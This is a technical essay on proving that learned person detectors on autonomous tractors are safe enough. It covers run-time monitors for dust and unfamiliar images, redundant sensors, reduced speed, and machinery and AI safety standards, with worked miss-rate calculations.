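Some operating limits are easy to check. A satellite receiver gives the tractor's position, a tilt sensor gives the slope, and the time and position give the height of the sun. Rain sensors and visibility meters can measure the weather. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that such checks are mostly simple rules, which engineers can verify and certify. But engineers can check a limit only if they have the data for it. In an experiment on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, Dario and colleagues could check the aircraft's position and angle but not the weather, because the images came without weather data.

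Even a good visibility meter measures only the air around it. If a tailwind blows dust past the tractor, the cloud that hides a worker may be 8 m ahead of the meter.

The state of the crop is even harder to monitor. A lidar can measure the height of maize, but no instrument measures whether a field resembles the images a particular network was trained on. Storm-flattened wheat full of weeds may be within every written operating limit but absent from those images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same gap for a European car that encounters a rare European road sign. The car is within its operating limits, but its sign detector was trained on too few such signs.

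Other limits cannot be checked without solving the original detection problem. In a second example from Felske and colleagues, on cultivation, the limits exclude people 2 m tall or more because the hypothetical detector might mistake them for trees. The tractor would have to recognise a tall person as a person to obey this limit, so the limit records a known failure but does not protect anyone.

### Scoring an image against the training data

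A run-time monitor can try to recognise unfamiliar conditions from the images themselves. One common approach is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that differ from the training data.

Dario and colleagues built a simple version of this monitor. They calculated the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail of every training image. They then fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and marked off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. In use, the monitor calculates the same four properties for each new image and rejects the image if any of them falls in the marked-off range.

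Dust blurs edges, so this monitor might well reject a dusty image, but a child half hidden in maize covers too few pixels to change any of the four properties much.

The monitor also raises false alarms on ordinary images. If the check on each property independently rejects 1% of images that are just like the training images, the four checks together reject about 4%. The example tractor takes ten sets of images a second, so it would get a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average. The monitor therefore has to wait for several rejected images in a row, and the tractor moves half a metre with each one.

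*Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a monitor that stopped a small robot when experimenters dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The monitor's measured delay never exceeded 800 ms. At 5 m/s, a tractor with an 800 ms delay would travel 4 m before braking and another 5 m while braking, so it would drive up to 9 m into the dust.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress that an unfamiliar image may be safe and a familiar one dangerous. They would judge a monitor by how many of the detector's errors it catches rather than by how many unusual images it finds.

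### Comparing recent images with the training data

SafeML is a family of methods that examine a batch of recent inputs instead of a single one. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. During development, engineers record a cumulative distribution function for each feature in the training data. This function gives the share of values at or below any chosen value. In operation, the monitor buffers inputs, calculates the same functions for them and measures their distance from the training functions. If the distance is below a threshold, the machine keeps using the network. If it is slightly above, the monitor can collect more data, and if it is far above, an operator can take over.

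SafeML can use several distances to compare training images with recent ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. If 30% of training images but 80% of recent images have a contrast below some value, the distance is at least 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If dust lowers the contrast of every image by 0.1, the distance is 0.1.

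In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) used the Wasserstein distance in a simulated line of vehicles that read speed-limit signs. For each colour (red, green and blue), they calculated a p-value, the share of random resamples that were at least as far from the training data as the new input. If any p-value was 0.01 or lower, the vehicle treated its reading as unreliable and switched to a simpler form of cruise control.

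The example tractor takes ten seconds to fill a buffer of 100 sets of images and travels 50 m in that time. SafeML is therefore better suited to gradual changes, such as growing maize or mud building up on a lens, than to a sudden cloud of dust. With three p-values and a limit of 0.01 for each, 1 to 3% of ordinary buffers would trigger a false alarm, or about 4 to 11 an hour.

The number could be much higher in a field. Training images come from many fields and times of day, while 100 consecutive images show one strip of one field in one light. As a group, those 100 images can differ from the training data even if each one resembles images in it.

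The monitor's threshold is also hard to set. If it is too low, the operator gets too many alarms, and if it is too high, the monitor misses dangerous conditions. Farhad and colleagues start from the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the network got wrong, which requires enough errors to measure. Their traffic-sign network was right 99.73% of the time, so they withheld one kind of sign to produce more errors. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 would give its developers even fewer. Methods for setting the threshold automatically exist, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes the task as a challenge.

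### The Munich image-quality model

A team at the Technical University of Munich and the electronics company Sensor-Technik Wiedemann developed the image-quality model for autonomous tractors mentioned earlier. *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that estimates how much confidence to place in a camera's ability to perform a particular detection task with its current image. If the confidence falls below a set level, the model can alert an operator or trigger another response. Because the estimate is specific to the task, the model should be less likely than a pure out-of-distribution score to reject images that are unusual but harmless.

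The 2024 model classified about 90% of validation images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly, it would reject one good image in ten, or about one a second on the example tractor. In *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed. It classified about 97.6 to 98.9% of them correctly, which means between 18 and 38 errors.

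A manufacturer needs to know separately how often the model accepts unsafe images, which endangers people, and how often it rejects safe ones, which stops the tractor. Accuracy counts both errors together. If the five kinds of image were equally common and only the clear ones were safe, a model that rejected every image would be 80% accurate.

Airborne dust is not among the five kinds, so the result does not show how well the model would work behind a cultivator. The team also told MIRMI that realistic poor-quality images had been difficult to generate. The model's accuracy on a working tractor could therefore differ from that in the test.

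### How much monitors improve a detector

Dario and colleagues report unusually complete figures, covering both the errors their monitors caught and the correct results the monitors rejected. Their runway-detection network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images, including those where it found the runway but located it imprecisely.

They tried three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operating limits, and the second used the four image properties. The third recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in training, enclosed them in boxes, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside the boxes.

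The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images needlessly rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

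The three monitors together caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was wrong nearly as often on the images the aircraft still used as it was on all images. Dario and colleagues consider such monitored systems unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

On artificially degraded images, the image-property monitor sometimes rejected far too many images and sometimes far too few. In the thickest fog, it rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71% of them. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. A film of dirt on a tractor's lens might have a similar effect.

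The internal-values monitor can catch a false detection more easily than a missed person. It checks the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when the network reports nobody.

These results come from a small network and simple monitors, chosen partly to illustrate the approach. Better monitors should catch more errors with fewer drawbacks. Any new monitor still needs to be evaluated with the same two counts, and a detector that is wrong on far fewer than 20% of images would leave the monitor far fewer errors to catch.

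### What a good monitor would do for the example tractor

In the earlier harvest example, 20% of encounters are dusty, and the detector's miss rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in clear air and 5 × 10⁻³ in dust average about 10⁻³, ten times the target. Suppose the manufacturer now adds a monitor that halts the tractor in 90% of dusty encounters. A halted tractor runs nobody over, so only the other 10% can contribute a dusty miss:

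0.8 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 × 10⁻³ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

The monitor prevents about seven out of eight misses, but the miss rate is still above the target of 10⁻⁴. To meet the target, the monitor would have to halt the tractor in 94% of dusty encounters.

This calculation counts encounters with a halted tractor as successes. If the manufacturer counts only encounters with a moving tractor, the miss rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and the monitor has to catch 96%. A test report should state which count it uses.

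A crew can test the monitor much faster than the detector. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor halts the tractor in at least 94% of dusty encounters, the crew needs 49 independent dusty encounters without a failure. This shorter test is the best argument for monitors, since even a modestly reliable monitor can make up for a detector that performs poorly in one condition. But the manufacturer still has to establish the detector's miss rates in clear air and in dust.

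The calculation also assumes that the detector performs equally well in dusty encounters whether or not the monitor detects the dust. If the monitor misses only thin dust, the detector probably misses fewer people in those encounters than assumed. If both the monitor and the detector fail when low sun lights up the dust, the miss rate will be higher than 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The monitor reduces working time. If a fifth of a ten-hour day is dusty, it stops the tractor for 1.8 of those two hours. Needless stops during 5% of the clear time would add another 24 minutes. At the runway monitors' 31% needless rejection rate, the tractor would lose more than three hours to false alarms alone.

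*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) notes that a robot always has to take some action, even when its monitor reports that a learned component is unreliable, and gives the example of a drone that has to land. A tractor can instead stop and wait for the dust to settle, but if the cultivator raised the dust, the cloud will return as soon as the tractor moves. On very dry soil, the farmer may need to drive the tractor manually or wait for rain.

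### When two sensors miss the same person

Instead of stopping in dust, the tractor could carry a second sensor that works better there. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 person in 100, and the tractor stops if either reports someone. The chance that both miss the same person is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss probabilities and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the result from 1 in 10,000, the value for independent misses, to 1 in 920.

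Weather creates such a correlation even if the sensors have nothing else in common. Suppose the second sensor has the same miss rates as the example detector, and the two are independent within each kind of weather. At harvest, each misses about 1 person in 960. To find how often both miss the same person, we multiply their miss rates separately for clear air and for dust, then weight each product by that condition's share of encounters. The result is 1 in 200,000 encounters, and almost all of these double misses occur in dust. Multiplying the overall rates instead gives about 1 in 925,000, which is too low.

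That would still be an excellent result. The main danger is weather in which neither sensor works. If 1 encounter in 100 happens in dust too dense for both, the two sensors together will miss at least 1 person in 100, which is a hundred times the target. The 2% allowance for common causes in the hardware calculation does not cover this.

Cameras and lidars can fail at similar dust densities. At the limit of visibility, an object keeps 5% of its contrast, and the lidar that Phillips and colleagues tested could measure the distance to a dull target only if at least about 6% of the light got through. If both figures refer to light crossing the cloud once, dust that hides a plain coat from a camera also nearly hides it from the lidar. Small particles affect radar less, but Visage Technologies' *Why Dust Is one of the Most Complex Problems in Off-Highway Autonomy* reports that dirt on the sensor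 weakens radar signals too, and that dense dust makes detection poorer.

A tall crop can block several sensors at once. Fawns hiding in grass are an extreme case, and a toddler lying in the same grass would be similarly hard to detect. Danish Technological Institute's *SAVA* cites a 2017 estimate by the Danish Hunters' Association that machinery hits up to 20,000 fawns a year in Danish fields. The project is testing sensors for machines from small robots to tractors.

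A learned record of a robot's recent state can partly compensate for a short sensor blockage. In *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection*, Schreiber, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave a field robot such a record, which reduced false warnings of navigation failure when something briefly covered all its sensors. The record cannot reveal a person who steps into the path during the blockage, and a tractor at 5 m/s travels 5 m for every second its sensors are covered.

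To measure the correlation between two sensors' misses, testers have to run both sensors in the same encounters and count how often both miss the person. When each sensor misses 1 person in 100, testers should see about one double miss in 10,000 encounters if the misses are independent, and about 11 if the correlation is 0.1. The Agro-Safety stand and the FieldSAFE recordings both used several kinds of sensor on the same people or dummies, so testers could start with their data, although the Agro-Safety articles from 2021 and 2022 give no miss rates. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) tested a monitor for camera and lidar perception on a model car in a laboratory, but evaluated it only qualitatively.

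The runway experiment is an example of such a comparison. Its three monitors individually caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the network's errors. Together they would have caught 51% if they had worked independently, and they caught 48%, so the errors they caught overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. This may not hold for a camera and a lidar in dust, but testers could check with a similar calculation.

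### A conventional laser channel

The second channel does not have to use machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. If the obstacle is too close, the robot stops, whatever the obstacle is.

A laser that stops the tractor for any object helps with people who look unfamiliar to a camera-based detector, because it does not depend on what people usually wear, although very dark cloth returns a weaker signal. Ferreira and colleagues warn that backup sensors cannot deal with changes of meaning, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter clothes. Their warning applies to a second camera with a similar network, but not to this kind of laser.

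However, the laser cannot distinguish a person from any other obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues consider stopping for every object too conservative for a car, but it may be acceptable for a tractor on bare soil or short stubble, where there are few objects. It would not work in standing maize, because the laser would detect the plants as obstacles and keep the tractor stopped.

A laser scanner that sweeps a plane 80 cm above the ground clears wheat 40 to 60 cm tall and should detect a kneeling adult, but it passes over someone lying down. Suppose 1 in 20 people in the tractor's path is lying down and the scanner detects everyone else. If the learned detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the two together miss 1 in 20,000, which meets the target. But if everyone the detector misses is lying down, the scanner detects none of them, and the combined rate is still 1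 in 1,000. The detectors in the NREC orchards were much worse at finding people in such unusual postures, so assuming independence is optimistic.

Either channel can also stop the tractor needlessly. If each does so twice an hour, for unrelated reasons, the tractor makes four needless stops an hour. A manufacturer might reduce these by requiring both channels to agree before the tractor stops, but the tractor would then fail to stop for anyone whom either channel misses.

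### Driving more slowly

The simplest measure is to drive slower, which needs no new sensor. At half the speed, the example tractor covers half the distance during the reaction time and a quarter of the distance while braking. It can then stop in time even if the detector reports a person at a much shorter distance, where there is less dust or fog in between. The table uses the tractor's dry-ground braking and the fog formula.

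| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Contrast left at 50 m visibility | At 25 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.8 m | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 3 m/s | 3.6 m | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| 2.5 m/s | 2.8 m | 85% | 71% | 43% |
| 1 m/s | 1.0 m | 94% | 89% | 74% |

A person at the stopping distance keeps more contrast when the machine travels at 2.5 m/s in 25 m visibility than when it travels at full speed in 50 m visibility. A manufacturer could therefore replace a single visibility limit with a speed limit that falls as visibility falls.

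A lower speed also makes a conventional laser more useful. If the laser guards a 4 m zone, the tractor can stop within it from 3.2 m/s but not from 5 m/s.

If driving at half speed cut the miss rate in dust to a tenth, the overall miss rate at harvest would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, the same as with the monitor at full speed. Using both would lower it to 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the target. The tenfold reduction is an assumption that a crew would have to test. But driving slowly whenever the soil is dry does not depend on detecting dust, so it still works when the monitor fails.

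Slowing down does not help with every missed detection. In the NREC orchards, the best detector overall was no better at detecting people who were mostly within 10 m than people who were mostly 10 to 20 m away. A person hidden by leaves until the last metre is safe only if the tractor is moving no faster than about 1 m/s.

People have more time to get out of the way of a slow machine, especially if it warns them. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models the robot, its perception system and the people near it, and calculates how much a better detector or a more elaborate warning system would reduce the risk. A horn still works in dust. It helps least with people who are asleep or wearing ear protection, and someone asleep on the ground is also among the hardest for the sensors to detect.

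Slower driving makes the job take longer. A ten-hour job takes twenty hours at half speed, or twelve if the tractor slows down only for the dusty fifth of the work. Some tools also work properly only within a certain range of speeds. And if people walk into the field at a steady hourly rate, doubling the length of the job doubles the number of encounters, so halving the speed has to cut the miss rate per encounter by more than half to reduce the number of people missed per field.

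## Standards for sensors and AI, and attempts to apply them

A manufacturer that has set operating limits, added a run-time monitor and slowed its tractor must still show an assessor that the tractor is safe enough. ISO 13849-1 and ISO 25119 do not account for people missed by a working detector. Several other standards documents address parts of this gap. The series on sensors that protect people sets numerical limits on how often a sensor may make a wrong decision. The others mostly offer design principles, a development process or advice.

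### Design principles for farm machines

Part 2 of ISO 18497, the series on farm automation, covers obstacle detection. Its final draft, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), also has clauses on operational limits, monitoring and faults. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risks. If contact with people is a significant hazard and the manufacturer relies on an obstacle protection system to prevent it, that system must follow the draft's principles.

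The draft leaves more detailed requirements to standards for particular machines, which take precedence wherever they differ from it. According to its introduction, farm machines and their functions vary too much for one set of requirements. For the same reason, the committee decided against using the six levels of automation for cars. An annex covers obstacle detection performance, but it is informative, so any figures in it are advisory. The binding references include ISO 13849 and ISO 25119, but not the specification for protective sensors or any document on AI.

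The draft addresses changing conditions through operational limits and monitoring. It does not cover forestry or driving on public roads, so a tractor that drives itself between fields on a public road needs other rules there.

### Sensors that protect people

IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) sets requirements for sensors that protect people from machinery, and its scope mentions agriculture. It is a technical specification, which the IEC can publish when a subject is still under technical development. The committee wrote it because the general functional-safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect its target under operating conditions.

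Under the specification, a sensor loses its detection capability whenever it fails to detect something within the manufacturer's stated limits of use, even if no part has broken. Working cameras that miss a crouching child have therefore lost their detection capability, unless they missed the child in conditions the manufacturer had excluded, such as dust.

The specification sorts sensors into performance classes, which correspond to the performance levels of ISO 13849-1. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, a paper from 2020, quotes the probability of a correct decision that each class requires, together with a formula:

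P > 1 − L/D

Here L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, D is the number of demands per hour (times a person is in the zone), and P is the share of those people the sensor detects. The sensor misses D × (1 − P) people an hour, which has to be less than L.

The quoted values fit the upper limits of PL a to e if the demand rates are those in the third column. The last column applies the earlier rule for a test without misses.

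| Class | Wrong decisions allowed | Demands that fit this value | Encounters without a miss, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 420 | One a day | 1,250 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | One an hour | 300,000 |
| C | 1 in 330,000 | One an hour | 1 million |
| D | 1 in 4 million | Four an hour | 12 million |
| E | 1 in 40 million | Four an hour | 120 million |

With one encounter per 100 hours, the formula gives the example tractor a target of 1 miss in 10,000 for level d. The fixed value for class D is 400 times stricter, and a crew that staged an encounter every five minutes would need a million hours to demonstrate it. The fixed values are meant for a high demand rate, so the formula suits a remote arable field better, but to use it the manufacturer has to know how often people enter the field.

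IEC TS 62998-1 also defines environmental influences and tests for indoor and outdoor use, and it limits how often environmental interference may make a sensor lose its detection capability. A sensor can output confidence information with its decision, which a tractor's controller could use to slow down in haze. A table caps the class that a manufacturer may claim for two combined sensors. However, the specification takes most of its environmental classes from general standards on environmental conditions, and rain and temperature are easier to classify this way than a stand of half-grown maize.

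After the first assessments of sensors under the specification, the committee saw a need for more guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms, which it provided in IEC TS 62998-3 (2023). This document has separate flowcharts for algorithms based on requirements and algorithms based on training data, so it does not rule out learned detectors. It also warns that repeating patterns and low contrast can affect sensors that measure distance by triangulation, such as stereo cameras. Crop rows are a repeating pattern, and a program that matches a plant in one image with its neighbour in the other will calculate the wrong distance.

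The IEC is turning the first part into a full standard. The draft, listed in a standards catalogue under its Slovenian title, *Varnost strojev* (IEC, 2026), went out to national committees on 6 February 2026. Voting closed on 1 May, and the catalogue gives September 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft adds requirements on security vulnerabilities and an option to consider "practical use" when choosing the required class. The 2023 guidance defines practical use as real situations and events, which may go beyond the intended use. For a field beside a footpath, practical use would include walkers who ignore the signs.

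Both the 2019 text and the draft leave out "proven in use", so a manufacturer can't use either to derive a performance class from a fleet's operating hours.

### A proposal to rate learned components like sensors

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* proposes applying the sensor formula to learned components, on the grounds that a network's output varies with the environment, as a sensor's does. In the paper's example, a network measures distance with normally distributed errors. The developers choose a range of acceptable error and check that the error stays within it with the required probability.

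Suppose the errors in the example tractor's distance measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Only overestimates are dangerous, because they make the tractor brake too late. An overestimate of more than about 5 standard deviations occurs once in 4 million measurements, so for class D the tractor would need an extra 0.5 m of stopping distance. For the target of 1 in 10,000, it would need an extra 0.37 m.

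The calculation depends on the shape of the distribution far from its centre, where a test of ordinary size provides no data. Suppose that in 1 measurement out of 1,000, the program confuses the worker with the maize behind them and overestimates the distance by 3 m. The standard deviation rises only from 0.10 to 0.14 m and the calculated allowance rises only to 0.7 m, but errors larger than this allowance occur 4,000 times as often as class D permits.

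If the network fails to detect a person, there is no distance to evaluate. The formula still applies to these misses, but testers have to count them in encounters, and the normal distribution no longer reduces the amount of testing needed.

The paper compares this idea with four others: a separate safety monitor, three or more redundant networks, an assessed development process, and a record of proven use. It scores each idea from 0 to 3 on four kinds of cost and difficulty, so lower totals are better. Rating by the sensor formula and proven use score 5 each, the monitor and the assessed process 7 each, and redundant networks 11.

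These scores are rough judgements of effort, not measures of safety. The paper gives measuring and evaluating a component's output only one point, meaning little or easy work. That is plausible for class A, which requires 1,250 encounters, but not for class D, which requires 12 million. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its scores. It recommends combining the formula with techniques that explain a network's results, and says this will probably solve the problem only partially.

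### Advice on machine learning in machinery

The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to include machine learning in a risk assessment. One of its examples is a herbicide sprayer whose cameras distinguish weeds from crops. Machine learning adds no hazard there, because a filtered or pressurised cab protects the operator whichever nozzles open. Another example is a driverless factory truck that chooses its own route among people. The report concludes that ISO 12100 can completely address the risks of AI as long as the machine stays within limits the manufacturer has set.

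For the truck, that conclusion depends on sensors that detect bystanders. The report excludes safety-related sensors that use AI, so its conclusion does not cover a tractor with a learned detector. The report gives no failure rates, and it handles change by fixing the machine's limits in advance.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, is an advisory document that covers AI inside a safety function. It notes that established functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It classifies AI technologies by how far they can comply with existing standards, and classifies uses of AI by their effect on the final system, to give a qualitative overview of risk. The report also discusses supervision functions, redundancy, statistical evaluation, and ways to extend the software rules of IEC 61508 to learned components.

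ISO/IEC covers conditions that change after training more fully than the 2021 report does, with passages on environmental change and drift. It also warns that continued learning can make a model worse at rare cases, because common observations come to outweigh them. For example, a network retrained mainly on images sent back by a tractor fleet may become worse at recognising someone lying down, because most of the people in those images will be standing in plain view. The ISO/IEC report adds that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, since the function moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

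A technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence*, will contain examples of application. That part was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues call TS 22440 the most promising of the coming documents but say nobody can apply it yet. They work at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that is helping to write the specification.

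### Processes from the car industry

Car makers have gone further with standards for such failures. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system, introduced the term "triggering condition" for circumstances that can expose a weakness. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend building a library of these conditions before and during development. For the example tractor, the library might contain a low sun, dust behind the cultivator and a child half hidden in maize. The developers would then test the detector under each condition and either improve it or exclude the condition from the operating limits.

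A library of this kind covers changing conditions only if someone has thought of them, and it does not set how rare a miss has to be. ISO 21448 has included an annex on training learned components since its preliminary 2019 version, but *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* found no specific criteria in it.

The Munich team's image-quality model for autonomous tractors follows the approach of ISO 21448, because the fog, dirt and other image faults the model checks for are triggering conditions for a camera-based detector.

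ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, its development cycle is based on the premise that nobody can fully specify a learned function at the start. Developers define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose a model, evaluate it, and look for ways to deal with the weaknesses they find. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the system is safe enough. They then assess how confident they can be in the argument. After release, they monitor the system and use what they learn in further development.

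The process includes an overview of possible methods and metrics, but developers have to choose the target values themselves. Two attempts to use it for machinery show how difficult that is.

### Fraunhofer's person detector for a robot arm

Kurzidem and colleagues worked through the cycle for a robot arm in a production hall. Trained workers walk around the arm, and driverless vehicles bring goods. The arm must stop for a person but should keep working when only a vehicle comes near, so a sensor that reacts to every object would stop it too often. Three ceiling cameras cover the area from different angles. A learned detector identifies people and vehicles, and a conventional motion-detection program serves as a fallback.

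The chosen target was PL b, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. In a test on 2,520 images, the detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people, or 25%. The images included many difficult cases, such as people who were partly or fully covered, so this figure does not estimate how often the detector would miss people on a normal working day.

To reach the target, they propose combining the results of nine successive images. If the detector misses a person in each image with probability 0.2518, independently of the other images, it misses the person in all nine with probability 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is less than 10⁻⁵.

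However, this compares a probability per person with a limit per hour. If one person an hour comes near the arm, the system misses 4 × 10⁻⁶ people an hour and meets level b, but with ten people an hour it misses 4 × 10⁻⁵ and only meets level a. At ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 groups of nine images. If someone worked beside the arm all the time, the system would miss them in all nine images of a group about once every 62 hours.

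Kurzidem and colleagues state that the calculation holds only if the images are statistically independent, but the weaknesses they found suggest that the images are not. Their examples include a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person carrying a box that hides most of the body. Both look much the same in nine successive images. If 1 person in 100 is in a position that the detector never recognises, combining images cannot lower the miss rate below 1 in 100.

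Their remedies suit the hall, where a camera on the other side may see the person behind the box and the motion detector can pick up someone in an unusual pose. Neither transfers easily to a tractor. Cameras mounted on one machine cannot view a patch of maize from behind, and everything in their images moves while the tractor drives. A motion detector would also do little to detect a sleeping person.

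The operating limits also reflect conditions in the hall. They are based on an assumed maximum walking speed of 1.6 m/s, which is reasonable for trained workers, but a five-year-old can run more than twice as fast.

### The Chalmers and RISE access system

The bachelor's thesis *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) combined ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1. It was written at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden with the research institute RISE. Despite the thesis's title, the system recognises faces at a gate in front of a rotating machine rather than looking for people in a machine's path. If it identifies an authorised person, the gate unlocks and the machine changes to a low-energy mode. The dangerous error is letting in an unauthorised person.

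The thesis assigns this function PL c, sets a target of admitting at most 1% of unauthorised people, and expects about ten uses a year. If unauthorised people made all ten attempts, a system that admitted 1% of them would wrongly admit one person every ten years on average, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is nearly four times the upper limit for PL c. To meet the limit at this rate of use, the system could admit no more than 0.26% of unauthorised people.

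The dataset has 1,800 images. Three people appear in 1,500 of them, and the other 300 belong to an "unknown" class, which includes empty backgrounds and objects. The best version of the network classified 97.6% of the test images correctly, averaged over five runs. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson point out that versions with similar accuracy can differ a good deal in how reliably they reject unauthorised people.

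The test set was a tenth of the data, so it contained only about 30 "unknown" images. Even if these had been independent pictures of different strangers, and the network had classified them all correctly, the test would have ruled out only a false-admission rate above about 1 in 10. Supporting the 0.26% limit would take about 1,140 strangers. The test images also came from the same recordings as the training images, which may have made the results too optimistic, according to the thesis.

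The setting avoids most of the changes a field machine has to deal with. The camera is fixed and indoors, the light should stay between 600 and 900 lux, and the thesis excludes rain, fog and snow. Following the dataset rules of ISO/PAS 8800, the students set a required value for each property of the data. They required images from at least two months and coverage of at least 30% of the input space. In a maize field, images from April and May would meet the two-month requirement but show no plants tall enough to hide an adult.

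The assurance argument assumes that the camera and computer do not fail, and hardware is outside the scope of the thesis. The argument therefore leaves out the failures for which ISO 13849-1 has a good method. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson describe the system as a conceptual demonstration, and list the lack of redundancy, fault diagnostics and independent monitoring among the reasons it is not yet certifiable.

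### What a certificate would have to cover

Neither project produced a certified detector. The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies. A buyer who sees a performance level on one of their certificates needs to check which part of the machine the level applies to.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* includes a concept in which a sufficiently independent monitor can stop the machine. Developers may then treat the learned component as not safety-related, and the monitor has to meet the required level alone. A tractor with a learned detector could therefore be certified to level d even though the certificate covers only a laser scanner and the brakes. This design is sound on bare soil. In standing maize, the laser would stop the tractor for every plant, so the manufacturer would have to switch it off, and the certificate would no longer be evidence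 of the tractor's ability to detect people.

A certificate that rated the learned detector itself would have to name the safety function, the operating limits, the assumed rate of encounters and the exact version of the network. A level that a detector achieved beside a robot arm is weak evidence of how reliable it would be on a tractor, even if both machines use the same network. After each retraining, it would be unclear whether the certificate still applied.

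### Can a documented process replace a measured miss rate?

The case for relying on process starts from conventional safety software, whose developers follow strict rules and do not have to state a failure rate, so one can ask why a network should need one. Measuring the rate may also be impractical, as it is for class D with its 12 million encounters. Kurzidem and colleagues argue that measurement alone cannot establish safety, because developers have too few test samples for statistically significant results. They would add evidence about general properties of the network. For example, developers might require that very slight noise in clear images cause no more than 0.01% additional errors.

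The opposing argument is that a good process does not have the same effect on a network, which reviewers cannot check against a specification. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* points out that a learned component can give wrong results even if its developers followed every step of a reliable process.

For the Chalmers system, for example, the students recorded the origin of every image, protected each one with a checksum and fixed the random seeds so that others could repeat the training. An auditor could approve all of these records without learning how often the gate would open for a stranger.

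A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It can combine both kinds of evidence. The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 is of this type. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson drew theirs in goal structuring notation, a kind of diagram linking a main claim to smaller claims, assumptions and evidence.

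For the example tractor, the main claim might be that hardware failures and missed detections together endanger people no more than 10⁻⁶ times per hour in daylight, without rain or dust, and in crops below knee height. The calculated PFH of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ would support the hardware part of this claim and leave 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for missed detections. With one encounter per 100 hours, the detector may then miss at most 1 person in about 14,700, and the crew has to stage about 44,000 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000. Adding the two rates makes the target harder to meet, but the sum describes the danger to a worker in the field better than either rate alone.

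The count of encounters is useful evidence only if the test images were not used in training, the labels are correct, the crew tested the version the manufacturer sells, and the test covered the stated conditions. Good process records can show all of this, and can also help an assessor justify a strong prior belief in the detector. The count shows whether the process produced a detector that works.

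A safety case can still look complete when its evidence is weak. The Chalmers argument includes a reliability goal for the network and lists evidence for it, but that evidence comes from images much like the training images. The manufacturer usually writes the argument for its own product, so an independent assessor has to look for reasons why each step might be wrong. For the tractor, the assessor might ask what happens when the cultivator starts to raise dust on a dry afternoon. If a monitor is meant to stop the tractor, the safety case needs test results for the monitor too.

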